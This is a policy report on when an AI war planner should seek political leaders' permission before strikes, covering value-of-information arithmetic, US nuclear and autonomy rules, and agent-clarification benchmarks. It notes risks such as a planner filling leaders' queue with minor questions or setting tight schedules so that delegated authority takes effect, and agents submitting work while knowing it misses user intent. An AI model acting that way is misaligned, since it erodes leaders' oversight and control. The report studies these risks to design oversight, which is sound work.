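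The framework comes from a survey of assistants for settings such as offices, wearable devices and classrooms, and nobody has tried it on a war planner. It assumes that doing nothing is always allowed, which suits an assistant that might interrupt someone's work but suits a fleet less well, since a commander with orders to defend his ships may not be free to do nothing.

### Why leaders might reserve a decision

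A reserved decision is one that leaders must take themselves, whatever the planner believes they want. One reason to reserve decisions is accountability. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) divides the people behind a military AI system into the developers who build it, the integrators who fit it into an existing organisation, and the users. When something goes wrong, people commonly blame "design faults" or "user error" and overlook the integrators. The paper also argues that it is almost impossible to prove that a decision to go to war was mistaken, because nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. That argument is about starting wars, but a first strike on the enemy's mainland raises the same difficulty. If the planner destroys the battery, nobody will learn whether it would have fired. Voters can't judge such a decision by its results, so it matters a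 great deal that they know who took it.

A prime minister who approves 200 strikes in an afternoon will take the blame for them without having thought about any. I take this as a reason to reserve few decisions for leaders, since the problem mostly disappears when a leader is asked about only one strike.

Legitimacy is a separate reason from blame to require leaders' permission. Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* lists four problems that her Australian research project studied, including how opaque algorithms affect the democratic and international legitimacy of decisions to use force. A planner may correctly predict how leaders would weigh sailors' lives against the risk of a wider war, but it has not been elected to do the weighing. No country would let a polling firm appoint the winner of an election, even if the firm could predict the result almost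 perfectly. The enemy may also care who decided. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks suggests in a brief for the same project that adversaries may forgive a human's error more readily than a machine's, which is plausible, though the brief offers no evidence for it.

But leaders routinely delegate lethal decisions to admirals, and few people think this illegitimate. Deeks herself recommends that senior leaders give clear instructions about whether the use of force may be delegated to autonomous systems, and by what standards. On this view, leaders don't need to make every decision, but they need to choose which ones to delegate. If a planner infers its own authority from their speeches, it makes that choice in their place.

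The remaining argument for reserving a decision for leaders is that it protects them from a planner that is confidently wrong, because the planner must get permission at p = 0.99 just as it must at p = 0.6. The protection is weaker if the planner's recommendation sways the leaders, as in the earlier example, where asking cut the chance of an unwanted strike only from 20% to 12%.

### What a reservation can get wrong

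The obvious objection is that people may die while the planner waits for permission. If the battery sinks a ship in that time, the sailors' families will take little comfort from knowing that the planner followed the rules. Leaders can answer that they knowingly accepted the risk, and that they could have granted the authority in advance if they had thought the risk too high. This is a good answer when leaders had foreseen the danger.

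The case for requiring permission is weaker for dangers the leaders hadn't considered, and no rule covers every case sensibly. Leaders who reserve decisions on "strikes on the mainland" are probably thinking of cities, but the words also cover a launcher on an empty headland that is about to fire at a hospital ship. Drafters could add an exception for imminent attacks, but the planner would then have to judge what is imminent, and the reservation was supposed to guard against relying on its judgement.

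The better argument for reserving a decision for leaders is that they can correct mistakes the rule makes. If the rule blocks a strike they want, they can approve it, but they can't undo a strike that an overly broad permission allowed. This argument fails when nobody can reach leaders in time, or when holding fire would itself be disastrous. Leaders should therefore leave the planner free to shoot down missiles already in flight towards their ships.

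The disagreement is mostly about how fast leaders can reply and how far anyone should trust the planner's confidence. Both vary by type of decision. The best candidates for requiring leaders' permission are actions that they can't reverse, that they have rarely had to decide on before, and that would change what the enemy thinks the war is about. *Proactive Service Agents* separates permission to read, to draft, to make reversible changes, to communicate with outsiders and to make irreversible commitments. For the planner, these might be studying intelligence, drafting a strike, moving a frigate, sending the enemy a warning and firing a missile. Leaders may want to reserve warnings as well, even though a warning destroys nothing, because it is a statement made on their behalf.

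### The rules in late 2026

Published American rules reserve very few decisions for political leaders, apart from the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), only the president can authorise nuclear use. He may consult his advisers but doesn't need their agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule him. Officers must refuse an illegal order, though doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. There is currently no other legal barrier to first use, though bills in Congress have sought to create one.

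None of this limits who or what prepares the president's options. He can choose from a book of prepared plans or, if there is time, ask for an alternative. If an AI planner wrote those plans, the president would keep his authority, but the planner would determine much of what he could order.

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement doesn't define control or provide a way to check compliance, and it doesn't mention warning systems, targeting or conventional strikes. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had gone further. It committed the US to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. "Informing" would cover a planning system, but a later administration can drop such a policy without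 asking Congress. Congress wrote a policy into the defence act for 2025 that protects the step after the president has decided. Under it, AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out his nuclear decisions.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, covers conventional weapons and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that this phrase has never had a clear definition. The directive applies to weapon systems, which may not include software that picks a target and passes it to a human pilot. It also leaves open whose judgement is appropriate. A lieutenant's approval of the battery strike might satisfy the directive even if no politician had considered attacking the mainland.

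The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to fill in some of the detail in June 2026. By the Arms Control Association's account, the committee's draft would require:

- human supervision, with ways to intervene, stop the system or take manual control;
- records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets;
- a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
- a ban on using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

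The draft defense bill omits the ban on AI choosing nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force. But the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) has one section on human oversight of force and another on using AI agents "at scale and speed".

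The records would help with accountability, since investigators could see why the planner chose the battery. The ban would not affect a conventional strike. Benjamin Zala, in another brief for Erskine's project, warns that conventional precision missiles can make nuclear deterrence more fragile. He recommends assessing the risks of using AI in such missiles and in early warning, as well as in launch orders. If the coastal battery can also fire nuclear missiles, the enemy may take its destruction for the start of a disarming attack, even though no AI was involved in a nuclear decision.

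These provisions were not law as of the latest available accounts. A Senate vote to take up the bill failed 50–46 on 14 July (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The House passed its own version 216–212 on 22 July (Stassis, *House passes $1.15 trillion defense bill in near party-line vote*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still described the Senate text as having passed only in committee.

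So leaders who want to decide on mainland strikes themselves can't count on these rules. They would have to require their approval for such strikes in their own orders and rules of engagement.

### Answering the question early

A standing instruction is an answer or authority that leaders give before a crisis, with stated conditions for its use. The planner can act on it without waiting for a reply. At p = 0.8, a live answer that arrives two minutes after the planner finds the battery is worth 35.3, after subtracting 4 for leaders' attention, while an answer settled the week before is worth the full 48. Deciding in advance also gives leaders time to argue about the matter, and the same answer can cover several batteries.

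The best-documented example is an authorisation that President Dwight Eisenhower signed in May 1957, which let commanders use nuclear weapons in defence without a fresh order from him. Detailed instructions followed in 1959, and the government kept them secret for decades. They covered attacks on the United States and major attacks on its forces abroad, but applied only when urgency clearly left no time for a decision by the president or whoever was acting in his place.

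Eisenhower's instructions restricted the authority to certain senior commanders, who could use it only until they could reach the president or his successor. The instructions described it as an emergency measure for a time when an attack might have cut communications, and required commanders to make sure that nobody assumed the authority through accident or misinformation.

These conditions are sensible, but they alarmed the next administration. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote to him that existing policy put a debatable emphasis on "decisions-in-advance, as against decisions in the light of all the circumstances". He warned that this emphasis, together with other features of US war plans, meant a subordinate commander might start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he faced a substantial Russian military action and couldn't reach Kennedy.

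Bundy noted that communications could fail at either end of the line. A broken telephone link during a limited clash could therefore look to a commander much like the emergency Eisenhower had in mind. The commander also had to judge for himself whether there was time to ask. An AI planner with similar authority could accidentally make leaders unreachable by filling their queue with minor questions, or leave too little time to ask by setting itself a tight schedule. Somebody other than the planner should therefore confirm that leaders are out of reach before any such authority takes effect.

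### How instructions go stale

Advance authority remained in place after Eisenhower left office, but some of the assumptions behind it became outdated. By 1968 the standing instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing during an attack on the United States, although the two countries had been open rivals for years. This applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental. In October 1968 Lyndon Johnson approved changes that allowed a response against one country alone and ruled out a nuclear reply to a conventional attack.

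An instruction can quickly lose its value, as the battery example shows. Suppose leaders tell the planner to strike such batteries, and mean it, but their aims again have a 10% chance of switching each month.

| Months since leaders gave the instruction | Chance that they now want the opposite | Value of a strike under it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 |
| 1 | 10% | 40 |
| 2 | 18% | 24 |
| 3 | 24% | 11 |
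| 4 | 30% | 1 |
| 5 | 34% | −7 |

By the fifth month, a planner that followed the instruction would do harm on average. An expiry date prevents this because the authority lapses unless leaders renew it. In this example, if the planner expects one strike and leaders can reply at once, asking again becomes worth the interruption after about eight days, so a week would be a reasonable term.

The instruction might lapse while nobody can reach leaders. The planner would then have to forgo a strike that is still worth 40 even under a month-old instruction, so it should ask for renewal a day or two early. Some events, such as a ceasefire or a change of government, should also end the authority at once, because a lot can change in a week of war.

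If the planner must report each time it uses an instruction, leaders who have changed their minds can cancel the instruction before it expires. Suppose an instruction covers ten strikes, one a day, and there is a 10% chance that leaders changed their minds just before the first. Without reports, the ten strikes are worth 400 on average. If leaders read a report after each strike and can cancel the rest, the average total rises to about 490, even after subtracting 4 per report for the attention it takes. Reports can't prevent the first unwanted strike, because leaders read them only after a strike has happened.

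The ledger in *Proactive Service Agents* accepts a withdrawal of consent only once someone has verified it. I think a war planner should at least pause and check when it receives a garbled order to stop, though it should never treat a garbled approval as permission. An enemy could exploit this by forging orders to stop, so the pause should be short and the planner should remain free to shoot down incoming missiles.

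### A combined rule for the coast

Leaders in the running example might put these pieces together as follows:

1. They reserve all strikes on the enemy's mainland. If the planner can't tell whether a target is on the mainland, it treats the strike as reserved. It proposes the strike, makes whatever preparations they have already permitted, and holds if it hears nothing.
2. They allow strikes on enemy warships outside the enemy's territorial waters, provided that the warship is within range of their own fleet, two independent sensors have identified it, and no neutral vessel is within five miles.
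3. This authority expires after a week, or at once on a ceasefire, a change of government or an order to stop. The planner reports every strike within ten minutes.
4. Within what they allow, the planner compares the value of striking, asking and holding.
5. The planner may always shoot down missiles in flight towards their ships.

Suppose the planner finds a missile boat that meets every condition in the second rule. As with the battery, a wanted strike is worth 60 and the target stays for ten minutes on average, but an unwanted strike at sea does only 40 worth of harm. If the planner is 95% sure that leaders want the strike, their answer is worth 2. Asking would take up 4 worth of their attention, so the planner strikes without asking.

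That afternoon the planner finds another boat, but it has just learned that envoys from the two sides are meeting in secret. There is no ceasefire, so it still has permission to fire, but it is now only 50% sure that leaders want the strike. Striking is worth 10 and asking is worth 20.6 if leaders reply in two minutes, so the planner should ask. Without the fourth rule, it might treat its permission to fire as an order.

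If a neutral tanker were two miles away, the planner would need permission no matter how sure it was. It would also need permission for a boat tied up at a pier, which it might otherwise argue is still at sea.

### What the reservation costs when the window closes

The battery falls under the first rule, so the planner proposes the strike to leaders, and the battery may leave before they reply. The table shows how much expected value is lost because the planner can't strike without asking. It assumes that the planner's probabilities and the leaders' answers are correct.

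| Leaders reply after | Loss at p = 0.8 | Loss at p = 0.95 | Loss at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 33 | 40 |
| 20 minutes | 18 | 46 | 54 |
| Never | 20 | 50 | 58 |

Reserving the decision for leaders loses nothing when p = 0.8 and they reply in two minutes, because the planner would have asked anyway. The loss is greatest when the planner is nearly certain and leaders are slow. If the planner is right, a loss of 33 is more than half the value of a wanted strike, and sailors may be harmed as a result.

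The planner's confidence may be too high, however. If it reports 95% confidence and leaders take ten minutes to reply, the reservation still gives the better result on average if leaders actually want fewer than about 76% of the strikes that the planner is this sure of. With a two-minute reply, the threshold is about 90%, and the true share could easily be lower than that on a question leaders have never faced before. With slow replies, the planner would have to be badly overconfident for the reservation to give the better result by this measure, so the case for it would rest largely on accountability and legitimacy, which the 60 and the 140 leave out.

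Leaders can reduce the loss without giving the decision to a machine. They could authorise a minister to decide on mainland strikes in their place and keep one on duty at all hours. If that cut the reply time from ten minutes to two, the loss at p = 0.95 would fall from 33 to 7.

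## How well current AI systems judge when to ask

The planner in the earlier calculations always had the probability that leaders would object to the strike, such as 20% at p = 0.8, and could use it to calculate whether to ask. A real system first has to notice that it doesn't know what someone wants. Most of the evidence on whether AI systems notice this, and whether they then ask, comes from programming and office work, where researchers can check the result.

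### How quickly an answer loses its value

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from the instructions for 84 tasks. They gave the AI agent this information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of steps it had taken with full instructions. In comparison runs, the agent either had the information from the start or never received it. The study covers four models and more than 6,000 runs. The tasks come from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests software tool use; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of code repairs.

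The table shows how often the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts when it lacked either the goal (what to produce) or an input (such as which file to use).

| Task and missing information | Full instructions | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tools, goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Software tools, input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
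| Office work, goal | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Office work, input | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Code repair, goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Code repair, input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

In tasks that used software tools, learning the goal 10% of the way through was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but by 70%, learning it no longer helped. Gulati and colleagues conclude that a missing input stays useful until about halfway through a task. The evidence for that is thin, since the difference between 0.36 and 0.33 is about one case in 28.

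The result for goals is more striking, but it is based on 18 task-model pairs, which could come from as few as five tasks. These tasks took only 6 to 20 steps, so "10%" means the first or second step. The practical finding is that an agent should ask about its goal before it starts work.

Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a simple bound:

value of an answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of the work so far that depends on the missing information)

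A late answer loses value here because the agent has already built on a guess. In the coastal example, it lost value because the battery might leave. A war planner could face both problems. If it spends an hour designing a campaign around the safety of the fleet and then learns that leaders care more about the mainland, it may have to start again, so it should ask about aims before it plans.

Gulati and colleagues' results don't support their further claim that an answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than no answer at all. In code repair, an answer 90% of the way through the task was better than none for every type of missing information, although some of those repairs took a single step, so answers at 10% and 90% arrived at the same moment.

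### Asking too much and too little

The same researchers then let three models decide for themselves whether to ask, running each through 100 sessions of office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through.

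Gulati and colleagues say that GPT-5.2 asked too much and that no model asked at the best time. Both judgements are doubtful. Every task in these sessions lacked some information, so asking in half of them isn't obviously excessive, though agents could sometimes infer the answer. In office work, it made no clear difference when agents received an answer about the goal, so these models may have lost little by asking late. The results do show that asking more questions doesn't guarantee better work, since Claude succeeded in 11% of sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%.

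The tasks came from a larger set in *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which measured how much agents gained from each question. On tasks using software tools, being able to ask raised the success rates of both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 32 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 gained less than half as much per question. The extremes were further apart in code repair, where GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and gained 22 points, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

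Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the person it could ask. Gain here means the increase in the average share of each task completed.

| What the model was told about the user | Questions in 300 attempts | Gain from being able to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Waiting to answer its questions | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Busy, but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
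| Very busy with high-stakes work | 124 | 16.7 points |

The model asked the very busy user less than half as many questions as the waiting one. The first 124 questions added about 0.13 points each and the next 142 about 0.06 each, so it mostly dropped its less useful questions. It also asked more often when the missing information was essential to the task. This behaviour matches the value-of-information formula, but besides describing the user's schedule, the note about the very busy user included instructions to interrupt only if going ahead would lead to a factual failure, and to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. Questions carried no penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model cut back by the right amount.

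Pu and colleagues observed that agents often made confident but wrong assumptions when an instruction was vague, such as "the file", and were more likely to notice a gap when the detail was missing altogether. This is worrying for military use because commander's intent is usually vague rather than missing. An order such as "Protect the fleet and keep the war from spreading" reads like a complete instruction, so an AI planner may not notice what it leaves undecided.

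### Noticing that something is missing

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 programming and database tasks to test how well AI agents judge when to ask. Each task has three to five gaps in its information, most of which become apparent only after the agent starts work. In one task, for example, the agent must count "quick pit stops" without being given a definition of "quick". The agent can question a simulated colleague, and it must ask about every gap to complete the task correctly.

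With full information, the four models in the original study solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for some of that information, they solved 5% to 39%. In software engineering, the rates fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on databases, where it asked for 61% of the missing information, while GPT-5.3-Codex asked for 14%. In both areas, at least four in ten questions addressed none of the missing information.

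Suppose the planner in the coastal example notices 61% of the time that leaders' aims are in doubt, and otherwise assumes that they want the strike. If the true probability that they want it is 0.8, asking is worth 48 and striking is worth 20, so the planner averages about 37 and makes an unwanted strike in 7.8% of cases. More accurate calculation wouldn't help in the 39% of cases where the planner doesn't realise there is anything to ask.

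Newer models do far better. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* in early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3, compared with 38.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9.7 for GPT-5.4. The scores are unlabelled but appear to be the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. The set-up may have changed since the original study, because the text beside the ranking still lists Opus 4.6 at 24%, but the best score on the current list is still about twice that of Opus 4.6.

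However, a war planner gets only one attempt. A model with a 77% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts could have a single-attempt success rate as low as 39%. Claude Fable 5.2's single-attempt rate is somewhere between 39% and 77%, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. The ranking also leaves out how many needless questions the newer models ask, which matters nearly as much to an overloaded leader.

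The tests in *CONTRA* (2026) suggest that in October AI systems still had trouble asking necessary questions without also asking unnecessary ones, at least with somewhat older models such as GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5. Coding agents that decided for themselves when to ask often missed necessary questions. An older method, which writes several versions of a program and asks about differences in how they behave, raised many unnecessary ones. *CONTRA* filters its questions more strictly, and it scored better than these methods with all four agents tested when each could ask at most five questions.

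### Training and instructions

Models can apparently learn to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a fairly small model with a reward of 0.3 for each question about information that was actually missing, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a bonus for the share of missing information it identified. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software engineering tasks, and vice versa.

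Leaving aside the bonus, those numbers make a question worth asking whenever it has more than a 25% chance of finding a gap. Because that threshold is fixed, training a planner this way would give it no reason to be more careful about a strike on the mainland than about a patrol route.

Instructions can matter as much as training. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding agents first with their standard settings and then with detailed guidance on when to ask and an extra tool for asking. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, went from solving 7% of tasks to 53%. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, only went from 3% to 15%. Codex did best when told that it must ask and would fail otherwise, but this wording did little for Claude Code. Claude Code improved more when the instructions stopped it from treating hints in the existing code as an answer.

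So testing the underlying model is a poor way to predict how often a finished planning system will ask. A contractor could change the number of questions that reach a prime minister nearly tenfold by rewriting a page of instructions, roughly as happened with Codex. Staff should repeat the tests after any such change.

### What agents do at work

Outside the laboratory, agents rarely ask. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions that software developers agreed to share. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and objected to or corrected its work after about 46% of their prompts.

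Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed the company's own usage data, is more favourable. It found that Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and asked more often than users interrupted it. The two studies may differ because the developers Baumann and colleagues studied were early adopters working on public projects. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of stops. Only 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% were to get approval.

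Many of the objections behind the 46% were reports that the code didn't work, which asking about the user's wishes would not have prevented, so the figure doesn't show that agents ask far too little. In programming, it also makes sense to act first and accept corrections, as with the frigate that leaders could call back. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents of many kinds, only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

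Asking few questions may therefore suit the work these agents do now. The risk is that developers build a war planner from a model that learned when to ask from coding tasks, where a wrong guess usually just wastes some time and annoys the user.

### Confidence about what someone wants

The calculations for the battery also depend on p being accurate. If a planner reports 95% confidence that leaders would want a strike, they should turn out to want about 95 of every 100 such strikes.

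The failures in HiL-Bench offer indirect evidence of how well AI systems judge when to ask. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed attempts. In the database tasks, 76% to 88% of the reasoning failures by OpenAI's models came from applying a wrong belief, and these models rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, recognised that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway in 45% of its failures classed as a mismatch with what the user wanted.

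These faults need different remedies. If a planner's estimates show that it is uncertain but it acts without asking, it needs a better rule for deciding when to ask, and a method like Dong and colleagues' could supply one. The same method would do little for a planner that is confidently wrong, because it would calculate that a question is worth almost nothing.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Staff could have the planner predict leaders' decisions on a series of proposals, with a probability for each, and then compare the predictions with the actual decisions. Earlier in this report, with a ten-minute wait for a reply, requiring permission was better if leaders wanted fewer than about 76% of the strikes that the planner was 95% sure they wanted. Fifty predictions at 95% would usually be enough to tell an accurate planner from one that is right only 76% of the time. With a two-minute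 wait, the threshold was about 90%, and telling 95% from 90% would take around 300 predictions.

### AI in military staff games

Military experiments are closer to the setting this report covers, but they have mostly studied what staff do with a machine's advice. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. Both used Donovan, a Scale AI planning tool that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o.

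In a game about the Pacific, a team asked Donovan for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits, and the players took half an hour to realise this. Even then, one of them defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. In the other exercise, army strategists wrote a policy response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, but neither they nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, which the lead facilitator thought they should have considered.

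Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o is several generations old. They argue that such models can't reason about situations without precedent, but the second exercise isn't enough to support that claim, because the human strategists missed Taiwan too.

As Wilcox and Metcalf describe the games, staff questioned Donovan but it never asked them anything. In the Pacific game, it might have saved the half hour by asking about resources before it drafted the plan. Asking about Taiwan would have been harder, because neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned it. Like the ally in the earlier example, Taiwan was missing from the planner's list of considerations.

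Wargames in which language models play the commanders have a similar limitation unless the rules let the model consult a superior. If a model has to choose a move every turn, an aggressive move may show what the model guesses when nobody will answer its questions, but it can't show whether the model would have asked first if it could.

### From missing facts to political aims

Most of the differences between the benchmarks and a war make asking easier in the benchmarks. HiL-Bench includes only missing information that has a single, unambiguous answer, and the simulated colleague gives that answer at once. In a war, leaders may not have decided whether the fleet or the mainland matters more, may need an hour to decide, and may change their minds afterwards.

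Training with this scoring could even discourage a model from asking the questions that matter most. The simulated colleague replies "irrelevant question" to anything that isn't on the designers' list of gaps, and each such question brings a penalty in training. But a planner on the coast most needs to ask about considerations that nobody listed, such as whether the ally claims the land under the eleventh battery.

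The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence of how a war planner would perform. The general faults are more likely to apply because they don't depend on the subject matter. Agents make confident assumptions when instructions are vague, and small changes in their instructions greatly change how often they ask. If a system doesn't ask what "quick" means in a database query when a colleague is available to answer, there is little reason to trust it to notice that two of the leaders' aims conflict. The rapid rise in scores during 2026 is encouraging, but a good score doesn't show how a model would behave when questions are burdensome and answers come late.

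### The missing experiment

The experiment that would help most is a crisis game with costly questions, delayed answers and aims that the planner can't see. It could work like this:

1. People with experience of government play the leaders. In some games the organisers give them private aims, and in others they have to work out their aims as they go.
2. The planner receives a short statement of intent and a stream of possible operations, some of which leaders have reserved.
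3. Leaders have other urgent work that counts towards their score, so every question costs them something. Some replies take a minute, some take 15, and some never come.
4. Before each decision, the planner records how likely it thinks leaders are to want the action.
5. The next day, leaders review each decision with all the facts and plenty of time. Their considered view is the standard for judging the planner.

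The organisers could compare a language model left to its own judgement, the same model with a value-of-information method, a simple rule such as "ask about every strike on the mainland", and a human staff officer. For each, they should count unwanted strikes, missed opportunities and the minutes of leaders' time used.

Such a game could also test whether a planner asks only when the answer is worth the delay. Suppose the planner has permission to strike, and replies take 15 minutes. At p = 0.8, it should stop asking about the battery, because striking at once is worth 20 and asking is worth only 6.7. At p = 0.6, it should still ask, because asking is worth 4 and it would otherwise hold. A planner that asks less in both cases is reacting to the delay without comparing the values of its options.

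The main obstacle is the number of games needed. To distinguish a 20% rate of unwanted strikes from a 12% rate with reasonable confidence, the organisers would need about 330 decisions for each version of the planner, or 33 games with ten such decisions each, which is more than former ministers will play. Simulated leaders could replace them in most games, but would answer from aims written in advance, so the games with undecided leaders would still need people.

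The War College would be a natural place to start, since it already runs games with trained staff and an AI planning tool and, according to Wilcox and Metcalf, is expanding the use of AI in its larger wargames. Scale AI could also help, since it makes Donovan and its researchers built HiL-Bench and LHAW. A first version would only need to add a player with hidden aims and a full schedule, and give Donovan a way to contact that player.
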